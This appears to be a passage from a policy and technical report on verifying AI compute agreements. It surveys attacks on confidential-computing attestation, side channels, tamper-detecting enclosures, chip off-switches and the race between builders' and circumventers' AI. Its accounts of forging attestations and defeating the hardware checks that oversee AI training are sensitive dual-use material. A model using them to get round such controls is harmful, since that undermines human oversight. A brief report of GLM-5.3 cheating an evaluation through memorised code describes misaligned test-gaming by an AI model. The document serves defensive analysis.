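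An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment for their attack, TEE.fail, using second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Sources differ on how long the attack takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for WireTap, a similar attack on servers with older memory. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail and notes that the attacker must also control the operating system, which a server's owner already does. None of these times includes the months of research beforehand.

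The fall in cost partly supports the premise about skilled work. These attacks seemed to need expensive equipment because few people knew how to manage without it. *Hello Again* (2026) describes an interposer attack on the memory chips that stop a computer from going back to old stored data. The attack required overcoming electronic limits, running at high clock speeds and reverse engineering each manufacturer's components. AI could plausibly help with all of this, especially the reverse engineering.

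A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops some writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. Intel's and AMD's encryption keeps the data secret but does not check that it is current. The parts cost $159, excluding research and assembly, and the interposer takes minutes to fit. On Intel's processors, the attack can make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. The researchers published their circuit diagrams and firmware, so the next attacker needs much less skill than they did.

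SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD both say they did not design these features to resist physical attacks. It adds that a simple software patch is not feasible. Intel had already indicated after TEE.fail that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The remedy is a new generation of processors, which involves the long wait for manufacture described in the calendar-time example.

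Two other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that forged AMD attestations every time researchers tried it. AMD responded with firmware updates about eight months after the researchers reported the flaw.

The other undermines a defence described earlier, in which AMD derives a processor's signing key from both its built-in secret and its firmware version. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the built-in secret, which cannot be replaced, from the first generation of processors with this defence. They could then forge attestations for every firmware version, including those that fixed the flaw they had exploited. AMD had acknowledged that flaw in 2021 without publishing technical details, and Shen and Qin worked out the rest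 by reverse engineering the firmware.

| Attack | What it broke | Equipment | Time at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel attestation, older memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation, newer memory | Under $1,000 | 3 to 15 minutes, depending on the account |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel attestation; limited effect on AMD | $159 | Minutes to fit |
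| Fabricked (2026) | AMD attestation | None | No physical access |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | The built-in secret of one AMD generation | None | No physical access |

None of these researchers reported relying on AI. Their attacks show how weak the protection already was on processors whose makers had never promised that they would withstand physical tampering. The attacks are poor evidence about hardware built to resist it.

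### What TEE.fail meant for Nvidia's GPUs

Customers who want confidential computing on a GPU receive two signed statements, called attestations. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), one comes from the server's main processor and covers the virtual machine, and the other comes from the GPU and covers the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel processor's attestation and paired it with an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer. The pair passed verification while their job ran on an unprotected GPU.

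They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip. That would probably be much harder, because a leading AI chip's memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. An inspector can still rely on a GPU's signature to confirm that it is genuine and has approved firmware. But if software on the main processor keeps a log of the GPU's jobs, she can't trust that log, because the owner can forge the software's attestation. She also can't be sure that the GPU that produced the signature is the one doing the work.

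Relaying of this kind is a general weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and that none stopped an attacker from presenting the customer with a genuine machine's attestation while diverting the data to another machine. Some verification schemes exclude the problem by assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of AI models, treats interposers and swapped GPUs as out of scope.

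Chuang and colleagues point out that blockchain networks that rely on these processors often let anyone with a valid attestation join. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had other controls on who could join or added some. Several now check that a machine is in a trusted company's data centre. A treaty inspector cannot rely on this check, because she suspects the company that runs the data centre.

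### Machine learning and side channels

An attacker who cannot tap a chip's wires may be able to measure its side channels, such as its power use, which varies slightly with the data the chip is handling. The attacker records the power use while the chip computes with its key, and each recording, or trace, is a curve with thousands of points. In the most powerful version of this attack, the attacker first trains a statistical model on an identical chip whose key is known, then applies the model to the target. Researchers measure success by how many traces of the target the attack needs.

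Neural networks have considerably reduced the number of traces needed on standard tests. One such test is ASCAD, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's public collection of traces from a small microcontroller running encryption software with a basic countermeasure. In 2020 Gabriel Zaid and colleagues reported recovering one byte of the key from 191 traces, compared with 1,146 for an earlier network. On a version with randomly shifted traces, which imitates a chip that varies its timing, their network needed 270 traces and the earlier one needed thousands. By 2022 Guilherme Perin and colleagues could do it with a single trace. Part of this progress comes from years of tuning on the same data, an advantage an attacker with a new chip would not have.

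Varying the timing therefore gives little protection against a good network. Masking can do much better. The chip splits each secret bit *x* into *d* random bits, called shares, so that

*x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *x*_d

where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who lacks even one share knows nothing about *x*, so the attacker has to read all of them through the noise. If the noise is *v* times as strong as the signal, the number of traces needed grows roughly as

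*N* ≈ *c* × *v*^*d*

where *c* depends on how good the attacker's analysis is. With *v* = 100 and *c* = 1, the attack takes 100 traces without masking, 10,000 with two shares and a million with three. A better neural network lowers *c*, but it cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed.

Masking works by multiplying the effect of noise in an attacker's measurements, so it gives little protection when there is little noise. Elena Dubrova and colleagues demonstrated this on Kyber, a newer quantum-resistant algorithm, running on an ordinary microcontroller. The software split its secrets into as many as six shares, yet their neural networks still recovered individual bits of a secret message more than 99 per cent of the time. Chip designers can add noise and keep the shares in separate circuits, but they must do so before the design is frozen.

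Designers can also limit how often a chip uses its key. Suppose an attack needs a million traces, one for each signature, and the chip signs at most 1,000 times a day. The attack then takes 1,000 days per chip. If machine learning cuts the number of traces tenfold, the attack takes 100 days, and the designers might respond by adding another share in the next generation.

Builders can run the same neural networks on their own prototypes, and because they know the random shares, they can see directly which share leaks and where, while an attacker has to infer this. But testing can miss a leak for years. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab extracted a signing key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites, with about €11,000 of equipment. Measuring the device took only minutes. The flaw was in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon, and had gone undetected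 through 14 years and about 80 high-level security certifications.

### Enclosures that notice an intruder

Side-channel and fault attacks generally require getting close to the chip, so designers try to keep the attacker out altogether. For decades, manufacturers of banks' cryptographic processors have wrapped the circuit board in a film of very thin conducting tracks. A battery-powered sensor monitors the tracks' resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the device erases its keys.

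Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for verification if nobody can tamper with a large number of devices without leaving traces. In their view, only guarantees about future use, such as a promise never to train a certain model, require an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker gets through.

Newer designs need no battery. Vincent Immler and colleagues developed a foil whose electrical properties differ slightly from one copy to the next because of small variations in manufacture. When the device starts, it measures the foil and computes its key from the result, so no key exists while the power is off. A hole in the foil changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the right key. The Ritual engineer's review describes a related four-year programme to make a signing chip whose key comes from variations in its own silicon.

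Sensors can also protect a whole server. In 2022 Paul Staat and colleagues put antennas inside a server's case and measured how radio waves bounced around in it. They could detect a needle a tenth of a millimetre thick entering the case, even with the fans running. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute works on detecting the change that an added component, such as an interposer, would cause in a circuit's impedance (its resistance to alternating current). At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, he presented approaches that use the physical properties of AI hardware.

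False alarms make all these sensors hard to use. If each chip's enclosure checks itself once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will average about 0.53 false alarms a year, and the owner of 20,000 chips would get roughly 10,500. If each alarm erased a key, this would ruin an honest owner. A dishonest owner could also blame real tampering on faulty sensors. Designers can make the sensors less sensitive, but then an attacker can do more without setting them off.

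Machine learning helps detect tampering, because a model can learn to ignore changes in the readings caused by heat, vibration and ageing. AI can also help lay out the enclosure's tracks and simulate how a hole would change the signal. Testing the design still requires drilling into real enclosures of different ages and at different temperatures. An attacker who buys a few enclosures can also train a model of the alarm to look for disturbances that don't set it off.

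Petrie and Aarne also want the enclosure to work with air and liquid cooling in AI data centres. They guess that owners would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required the enclosure, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Certification does not guarantee that an enclosure resists tampering. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson defeated the tamper protection of two certified card-payment terminals, one of them with a bent paper clip.

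### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

An enclosure no longer protects a chip once someone gets through it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection through the chip instead. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation such as routing data or adding numbers.

When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero and does not work. Each block generates a random number and sends it out, and an authority signs the number to create a licence. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls with every operation until the block needs a new licence. The block stores only the authority's public key, so it holds no secret to steal. Each licence works only once, because the random number changes.

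Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Such edits are usually made with a focused ion beam, but most of these machines cannot resolve features as small as those on a modern AI chip.

The number of edits matters more than the difficulty of each one. Suppose an attacker has to make 5,000 edits, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact. The chip survives them all with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI helps the attacker guide the beam so that only one edit in 10,000 ruins the chip, its chance of survival rises to about 61 per cent. But at ten minutes per edit, one chip would still occupy a machine for 35 days, and 10,000 chips would take about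 950 machine-years. The survival rates and editing time are invented.

Repeating a block does not protect against a mistake in its design, because every copy has the same mistake. If the signature check is wrong, an attacker may not need an ion beam. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in each chip, including some that do not use cryptography. AI should be useful for this because it could produce the different designs cheaply, help prove each one correct, and check the layout for any path through the chip that avoids the blocks. Anyone who steals the authority's signing key could also unlock every chip that accepts it. To limit this risk, Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches.

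Nobody has reported building such a chip, and Petrie's assessment of the attacks is theoretical. The design is meant to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a state that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal. The design would have to be built into new chips, and their owners would have to accept a remote off switch, which is what Chinese authorities worried about in Nvidia's products.

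### The cost of defeating 10,000 chips

If many chips share one key, whoever extracts it from any of them can impersonate them all. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues attacked a single machine and obtained the master key shared by every machine participating in Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million. Cancelling a shared key also cuts off every honest user, whereas with separate keys the defender can cancel only the stolen one.

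Let *R* be the cost of developing an attack and *c* the cost of carrying it out on one chip. Defeating *n* chips costs *R* + *c* if they share a key and *R* + *nc* if they do not. Suppose *R* is $5 million, of which $4 million pays for skilled work, and *c* is $20,000, of which $5,000 pays for skilled work and the rest for equipment time and ruined chips. If AI makes skilled work ten times cheaper, the cost for 10,000 chips changes as follows:

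| Keys | Without AI | With AI | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | $5.02 million | $1.4 million | 3.5 |
| A separate key in each chip | $205 million | $156 million | 1.3 |

The attacker also needs time. If each extraction occupies a laboratory bench for two days, 20 benches in constant use would need 1,000 days for 10,000 chips, and by then many of the chips would be close to obsolete. Laboratory capacity therefore limits an attacker when each chip has its own key, whereas the limit for a shared key is skilled work.

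These amounts are invented, and the comparison depends on *c* staying high. If somebody found an attack on AI chips as cheap as DDRop, which needs one $159 board per server, the parts for 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $200,000, and separate keys would hardly slow the owner down.

Separate keys also don't help if the verifier doesn't track them. Intel's processors have their own attestation keys, but a verifier who accepts any genuine key will accept the same stolen key from a thousand machines. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues suggested listing the specific processors in secure locations and rejecting all others. The inspector could similarly record which key belongs to which chip and check for keys that appear in two places. Such a register is cheap to keep and doesn't require AI.

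### Whether tamper detection can be good enough

Baker and colleagues see severe problems in untrusted suppliers and in insecure chips that may need replacing. They also list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things researchers have yet to develop, so a check moved to a separate device would still have to withstand tampering in the owner's building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop with hardware-security researchers, likewise calls robust protection against tampering essential, potentially even against tampering by states.

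Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were somewhat more hopeful. They accepted that an attacker who has the hardware is hard to stop, but thought that several layers of defence combined with tamper detection could make it harder to cheat in secret. According to the workshop's summary, relying mainly on what trusted chips report about themselves is not enough against a state, and outside measurements, such as power use, are in some ways harder to manipulate.

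Much of the disagreement is about what the protection has to achieve. Someone who needs every key to stay secret has good reason to be pessimistic after TEE.fail and DDRop, but a verifier who only needs to catch large-scale cheating can tolerate a few successful attacks. Suppose an expert can open an enclosure, extract the key and close it again without leaving a mark 99.9 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 chips, he would leave marks on about ten, and his chance of leaving none at all would be less than one in 20,000. AI might make him more careful, or it might help the verifier notice smaller marks. If all the layers share a weakness, though, he may be able to get through every enclosure in the same way without leaving a mark. Any marks he does leave are also useful as evidence only if an inspector examines one of the marked enclosures.

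## Who has the better AI, and when

Chips stay in use for years after engineers finish their circuits, so a check has to resist attacks that use later AI as well as the AI of its own day. This is a problem for the third premise of the symmetry argument, that both sides have equally good AI when it matters. AI matters to the builders while they can still change the mechanism, but it matters to a circumventer at the time of the attack, which may be much later.

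In September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nvidia announced that the H100 was in full production. No language model of that time could have helped the chip's designers much in searching for flaws. In late 2026 many H100s are still in use, and anyone who owns one can search its firmware with models that find flaws in operating systems and browsers.

### One chip's life

| Stage | Length | Whose AI matters |
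|---|---|---|
| Design, up to the design freeze | 1 to 4 years | The builders', for circuits and firmware |
| Manufacture of the first chips | Up to 6 months | The builders', mostly for firmware |
| Service | 5 to 6 years | The circumventer's, for circuits and firmware; the builders', for firmware |

The first figure is Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate for adding flexHEG hardware to the leading AI chip designs. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in 2021 that manufacturing a finished chip can take up to 26 weeks, including about six for assembly, testing and packaging. The service life figure comes from company accounts. In 2025 Alphabet was spreading the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had cut the period for some of its machines from six years to five because AI hardware was changing so fast. Owners can keep chips running for longer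 than that.

The builders can still make some changes after the freeze. If they find a circuit flaw in the first samples, they can change the factory's masks and wait some months for new chips, as Nvidia did in 2024 to fix a production problem with its Blackwell generation. They can also correct the circuits in later batches, but neither option fixes the chips they have already sold.

Suppose builders freeze a design at the end of 2028, sell the first chips in mid-2029, and the last chips stay in use until 2035. The builders checked the circuits with models from 2028 at best, while a circumventer may have models from 2035. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the hacking tasks AI models can handle by how long a person would need to do them. That length grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to roughly three hours in early 2026, and since 2024 it has doubled every 5.7 months. At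 this pace it would more than quadruple in a year. Extending the trend to 2035 would be guesswork, and a model that can handle longer tasks is not simply a faster one. Still, the circumventer of 2035 will probably have much better AI than the designers had.

### Unequal speed-ups

Anderson's result can be extended to cover this. Let AI make the builders' testing *D* times faster and the attacker's search *A* times faster. By the same reasoning as before, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of

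(*A*/*D*) × *K*/*t*

If *D* is 10 and *A* is 40, the attacker finds flaws at four times the original rate. In the earlier example, with *K* = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, the attacker would find one flaw every 500 hours instead of every 2,000. If the builders have the better AI by the same margin, the attacker needs 8,000 hours to find each flaw.

In the small-pool model, where the mechanism starts with only *N* flaws, the attacker's rate becomes

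*ArN* exp(−*DrT*)

Better AI for the attacker multiplies the rate, but better AI for the builders cuts it exponentially. With ten flaws, the results are:

| Model | No AI | *D* = 5, *A* = 5 | *D* = 5, *A* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool (multiples of *K*/*t*) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Small pool, thorough testing, *rT* = 1 (multiples of *r*) | 3.7 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| Small pool, brief testing, *rT* = 0.1 (multiples of *r*) | 9.0 | 30 | 121 |

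With thorough testing, an attacker whose AI gives four times the builders' speed-up is still worse off than if nobody had AI. He is better off only if his speed-up, *A*, is greater than exp((*D* − 1)*rT*). When *D* is 5, he needs a speed-up of more than 55 after thorough testing but only about 1.5 after brief testing. The figure of 1.3 is an average that includes the 93 per cent of cases in which the builders have removed all ten flaws and the attacker finds nothing, however good his AI is.

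There is some reason to think testing has been closer to brief than thorough. Hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies with such a programme seldom offered more than $100,000 even for the most serious hardware flaws. A state might value a way past verification at far more than that. Companies do test their own products, however. Intel reported that its staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it counted in 2024.

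### Flaws that earlier AI cannot find

Both formulas assume that better AI finds the same flaws sooner. Their main weakness is that later AI may find kinds of flaw that earlier AI could not. Builders using the earlier AI cannot remove such a flaw, however long they test. In the small-pool example with *A* = 20, adding one flaw that only the later AI can find raises the attacker's rate by 20*r*, compared with 1.3*r* from the other ten flaws combined.

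*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test that shows something like this jump. GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded at none, so the gain cannot be expressed as a constant multiple of their scores. The evidence is weak, though, because the test measured exploiting flaws rather than finding them, and a model with a 1 per cent success rate would still fail all 100 tasks more than a third of the time.

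Cryptography offers a purer example of a new kind of attack. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new method against the mathematical problems behind two of the newer, quantum-resistant standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the method needs a quantum computer and beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three companion papers support the security of related systems and that the discovery poses no immediate threat. Still, Anthropic has less long-term confidence in the mathematics of both standards than before and recommends systems that can switch cryptographic methods quickly.

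A chip can switch signature methods only in its firmware. Its first signature check is permanent, so that check will use the method its designers chose until the chip is scrapped. As a precaution, designers can require two signatures that rest on unrelated mathematics. For firmware, the US National Security Agency recommends signature methods that do not depend on the problems Anthropic's models attacked. A formal proof can show that a program checks signatures correctly, but not that a signature is impossible to forge, so it would not help here.

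### Defenders who get the model first

AI companies have begun to give defenders their strongest models before anyone else. Anthropic announced that it did so with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Apple and Broadcom. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) also lists Nvidia as a partner. Together, the three design a large share of the world's advanced chips. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants found over 10,000 vulnerabilities. A chip maker in the project could have searched the firmware of its AI chips, but its membership does not establish that it did.

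OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but, according to Axios, limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders through its Daybreak programme. The US government also has a 30-day early access programme. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite the government programme and Glasswing as ways for defenders to find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tools. They think AI could leave defenders ahead in cybersecurity, though not necessarily in fields such as biosecurity, where patching is much harder.

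Circumventers can catch up by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability. For hacking in particular, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on short tasks that each tested one skill. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI counts the short tasks as the stronger evidence because it has more of them.

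Newer estimates roughly agree. In an October Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

The gap also depends on the task. Kumari reports that on a test of exploits against part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, though Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by the security company Irregular, where it completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, a level of progress Irregular had first seen in a closed model from December 2025. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated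 its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them, the model's memory of the code from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. The model would lack this help on secret firmware it has never seen.

### What a head start is worth

The first chips go on sale up to six months after the design freeze. By then, a circumventer can probably download a model about as good as the one the designers used. The designers may therefore lose their whole lead before the first customer installs a chip, and the chips will then be in service for five or six years.

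For firmware, the builders regain their lead with each new model because they can search again before circumventers get it. In the large-pool example, the builders tested for 10,000 hours with a speed-up of 10, which equals 100,000 hours at the old speed. If they get a new model with a speed-up of 40 four months (about 2,900 hours) before the circumventer does, and search without a break, they add 2,900 × 40 = 116,000 hours at the old speed. When the circumventer gets the model, he finds a flaw about every 1,080 hours, compared with every 500 if the builders had not searched again. To get back to one flaw every 2,000 hours, the builders would need a head start of more than ten months.

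Builders could shorten that time by running more copies of the model, but a circumventer could do the same, which favours whoever has more computing power. The best open models need a lot of it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's recommended configuration for one of them, Kimi K3, uses 64 or more AI chips. A small smuggler could not afford that many and would have to rent access. An owner of 20,000 chips could use about 0.3% of them to search for ways around the chips' own verification.

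All these estimates cover only models that companies have published. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But a rival state such as China may have its own frontier models, including some it has never released, and its intelligence services may try to steal others. The lag between published models is therefore a better guide to a smuggler's capabilities than to China's.

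Under a treaty, each state would inspect the other. If the United States has the better AI, it has an advantage both in checking Chinese data centres and in deceiving the inspectors who visit its own. China would therefore have good reason to reject any check that is secure only when its builders have better AI than whoever is trying to defeat it. A small, fixed check with a formal proof would be easier to accept.

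### What can be repaired after sale

When a later AI model finds a flaw in a chip already sold, the maker can usually fix the flaw if it is in the firmware, but not if it is in the circuits or the permanent boot memory. New firmware can sometimes work around a faulty circuit, though this typically slows the chip. The workaround fails if the fault lets the owner load any firmware they like.

In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent boot memory of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia processor inside the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run unsigned software. Nintendo could correct the consoles it had not yet built, but no update could fix the millions that people already owned. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Apple and SpaceX among the companies whose secure boot has failed, but they also note that the record has improved in places. People used to break the iPhone's boot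 protection regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date.

Attackers may not have to wait for an update to learn from its fixes. Mozilla puts fixes in Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, each for roughly $1,000 in computing. Mythos Preview had done similar work with older patches, but anyone can download GLM-5.3. The makers of an open-source verification device would do better to publish the source of a fix only when the signed update is ready to install. A circumventer could still study the update, but would no longer have days or weeks to read about a flaw that nobody can yet repair.

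### The update channel as a target

An update channel lets the maker replace the firmware on every chip, so whoever controls it can install firmware that gives false reports. In an attack revealed in 2020, hackers slipped hidden code into a routine update from the software company SolarWinds. The update carried a valid signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In 2023 another group published private keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, including keys for checking firmware at start-up on more than 100 products. The matching public keys were burned into the hardware, so MSI could not simply replace them.

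AI probably helps with such break-ins, since AISI's network simulations test much the same skills. The builders can respond by keeping the signing key on a machine with no network connection and requiring several people to approve its use.

They also have to decide who signs firmware updates. The chip's maker normally does this now, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to a verifier. In a treaty, the prover would worry that an update contains a backdoor, and the verifier would worry that it weakens the check. Requiring both states to sign every update would address both concerns and make a stolen key less useful. It would also slow repairs, leaving the chips open to attack while the two governments reviewed each fix. They could agree on a faster procedure for urgent repairs, perhaps with physical inspections until both have signed.

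Updatable rules have the same limits. If a new model finds a way to disguise training as ordinary customer service, the parties can change what the guarantee processor looks for, but not the circuits that check the update's signature. The builders have to get that small part right before the design freeze.

### Replacing the device instead of the chip

Baker and colleagues warn that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of AI chips. A recent Nvidia chip costs about $30,000, so a million would cost about $30 billion, and factories could not make them all at once. Few governments would pay that much to fix a flaw that nobody had yet been seen exploiting.

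A separate verification device is easier to replace. Suppose one device watches a server of eight chips and costs $2,000 to make and install. A million chips need 125,000 devices, for $250 million, less than a hundredth of the price of new chips. These costs are invented, and they leave out the new design and the work of convincing both sides that it is safe. The AI chips can keep working while the devices are being replaced, but someone has to monitor them by other means. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest kinds of network tap need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and replacing that hardware would cost more.

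Replacing the devices regularly would also limit how far the circumventer's AI can get ahead of the builders'. If the parties replace them every two years, a circumventer is never much more than two years of AI progress ahead of the designers, instead of six or seven. The builders could also use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, which would let them repair even a flaw in the logic. But this would give the circumventer another update channel to attack, and the inspector could no longer learn the device's complete design by photographing its circuits.

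### Testing again with every new model

Testing should continue after chips are sold, even for circuits that nobody can change. If the builders learn of a circuit flaw some months before circumventers can find it, they can use those months to prepare a firmware workaround or send inspectors to the affected data centres. They might also stop accepting that type of chip as evidence, so that verifiers don't rely on a broken check.

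The arrangement depends on AI companies giving the builders access in time. Glasswing was mainly for widely used software, so a small group working on a treaty device might not qualify. Anthropic intends to extend similar abilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. Fist and colleagues recommend that the US government and industry set up a consortium to build verification prototypes, shared testing sites and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. This consortium would be an obvious candidate for early access. A Chinese verifier might well not get early access, and would then have to rely on Chinese models.

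Thirty days is also short. It may be enough to search a few thousand lines of boot code, but writing and testing a fix, then installing it on chips in many countries, takes longer. Anthropic said of its own project that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

### If the agreement also slows AI

So far we have assumed that *A* grows for as long as the chip is in service. An agreement that limits the training of new models would slow that growth for everyone who complies, including circumventers who only download what others release. Fist and colleagues discuss such "pacing", a capacity to limit the speed of automated AI research. They warn that without it, jumps in ability as large as Mythos Preview could, in the most worrying scenarios, come every week or even every day. A four-month lead would then mean a huge difference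 in ability, but the builders would have hardly any time to fix the flaws one model found before the next arrived.

A pause by one company changes little unless its rivals pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early December 2026 that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Six weeks is longer than the government's early access period but about two per cent of a chip's service life.

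Even a strict limit on training would not keep *A* fixed, because a circumventer can run an existing model with more computing power. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) more than tripled the length of the tasks it could handle, from about 3.1 hours to 10.5.

The limit also depends on the verification it is supposed to protect. While the checks work, nobody can train a much better model at large scale without being noticed, so the checks face weaker attacks. If a state does train one in secret, it gains a better tool for hiding the next violation. The chips would be safest if the limit took effect soon after the design freeze, when the builders' AI and the circumventer's were still close in capability. If the parties wait until the chips are five years old, the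 limit still keeps later models from circumventers, but not the five years of AI progress made since the chips were designed.

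## What a cheating state must achieve beyond breaking one chip

An owner who can load altered firmware on all 20,000 chips has beaten the check inside them, but has not yet trained a forbidden model. The owner still has to run thousands of chips for months, bring in the training data and get the finished model out, all without being caught by any other check or exposed by anyone who knows about it. The symmetry argument's fourth premise, that breaking the mechanism defeats the verification, omits these further requirements. The premise is closer to true for a smuggler, who may only want a few dozen chips to work in the wrong country.

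### Why a state has more to hide

Suppose inspectors have a 1 per cent chance of noticing a violation on any given day. They would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching a smuggler who needs ten days to move his chips and close his shell company, and about a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of catching a state that trains for 120 days.

A state also has more to lose. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, borrows a condition from cryptography for attackers who need to stay hidden. Cheating does not pay if

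*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is what discovery would cost the cheater, and *G* is what the cheater expects to gain. If a secret model is worth $20 billion to a state, and discovery would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost cooperation, any chance of detection above 40 per cent is enough to deter it. A smuggler might make $2 million on a shipment and risk only a shell company worth $100,000. Even certain detection would not put him off, unless it came in time to stop the chips.

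A state can build a copy of the verification equipment, practise on it in secret, and use only the attacks that worked every time. Cankaya accepts this but points out that an attack in the real data centre has to get past all the defences at once, on every attempt.

### Checks without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya assumes that rival states will not find a processor they both trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for treaty inspections and, according to Cankaya, failed with anything beyond extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses its own computers and checks the other's output, and the only parts both sides must trust contain no logic.

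The main one is the optical splitter, two glass fibres with fused cores. Light that enters the splitter comes out of both fibres, so two computers receive the same signal. An inspector can examine the glass under a microscope.

The AI chips sit in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and every cable that leaves a group passes through the verifier's network tap. The tap computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each batch of data and sends the verifier only the hashes. A splitter gives the owner a copy of whatever the tap sends. The owner has the same data, so it can compute the same hashes and would notice anything extra. The owner's equipment then re-sends the hashes on its own schedule, so that the tap cannot leak secrets through the timing of its light pulses. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes have not changed on the way.

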